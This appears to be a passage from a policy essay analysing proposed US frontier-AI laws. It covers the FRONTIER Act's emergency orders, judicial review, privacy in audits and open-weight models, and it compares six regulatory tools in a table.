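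The bill limits orders to disasters on the same scale as those SB 53 covers, but it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A model might meet that definition by posing a small but real risk today, even if any disaster is years away. Legislators could narrow the trigger by requiring that the disaster itself be imminent and that the order be based on published tests of what the model can do.

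The expiry limits of 45 and 90 days are useful, and the Secretary can't repeat a provisional order on the same facts. But an official could renew a final order indefinitely. Requiring a judge to approve each renewal would make it harder for a temporary measure to become permanent.

**Prompt court review.** Under the bill, no judge can examine the evidence until the Secretary issues a final order. The Fable controls lasted 18 days, so a similar order could end before any court reviewed the facts. An exception lets courts hear claims that the law itself or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. It is less clear that a company could use this exception to argue that a particular order punished it for its speech, as Anthropic argued against the Pentagon.

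Anthropic's draft has the opposite weakness, because a model could go on attacking computers while lawyers prepare the case. As a compromise, an emergency order could take effect immediately but expire after about a week unless a judge upheld it. The government would carry the burden of proof. This would meet much of what the Supreme Court required of film censors in *Freedman*. Some free-speech lawyers would still object to stopping publication before a judge has ruled, and no major digital-rights group is known to have endorsed an emergency power on these terms.

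The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict a model for "particular persons or categories of persons". An order aimed at foreign nationals would repeat the problem with Fable. Congress could forbid orders that a company can obey only by identifying all its users.

One provision that should appeal to critics of the June controls would make the bill's procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still try to avoid the procedure by citing a different reason, such as ordinary national security or a supply-chain risk.

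An order would do less against a model whose weights are already public. It would cover modified versions but bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it probably wouldn't reach strangers who already had a copy. The separate AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most advanced models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to use it, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). That duty would revive the dispute over SB 1047's shutdown clause unless it ends when the weights leave the developer's control.

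### Six tools and four objections

| Tool | Speech | Surveillance | Openness | Due process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Low risk for facts, higher for compelled opinions | Low | Compatible with publishing weights | Few problems if the duties are clear |
| Audit | Low if the auditor checks conduct, higher if it judges lawful answers | Depends on whether auditors can read users' conversations | Too costly for volunteers without an exemption | Developers need a way to contest findings |
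| Security duty | Low if it covers testing and theft | Low if monitoring stops at the company's own systems | Compatible if it excludes published weights | Needs specific standards |
| Liability | May lead developers to suppress lawful answers | Encourages companies to watch users | Heavy for developers who can't control copies | A court decides, usually after the harm |
| Emergency order | Serious if it stops a publication | High if it depends on who the user is | Can delay a release but not recall copies | Needs a narrow trigger, an expiry date and a prompt hearing before a judge |
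| Licence | The most serious, because publication needs permission | May require tracking of computing to find unlicensed training | Ends the freedom to publish covered models without asking | Needs clear criteria, a short deadline and quick appeal |

The privacy problem with audits would be fairly easy to fix. The FRONTIER Act gives assessors access to any records and systems they reasonably need, and it protects personal information only when a company publishes the assessor's report. An assessor studying misuse could therefore read customers' private conversations. Congress could require companies to remove names first, and allow access to identifiable conversations only when the assessor can't do the work without them.

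Licensing is much harder to fix in this way. Clear criteria and a quick appeal would make the process fairer, but developers would still need the government's permission before publishing, which is what many open-source developers object to. An emergency order lets developers publish freely until officials can point to a specific danger. But officials may not have evidence that an open-weight model is dangerous until thousands of people have downloaded it.
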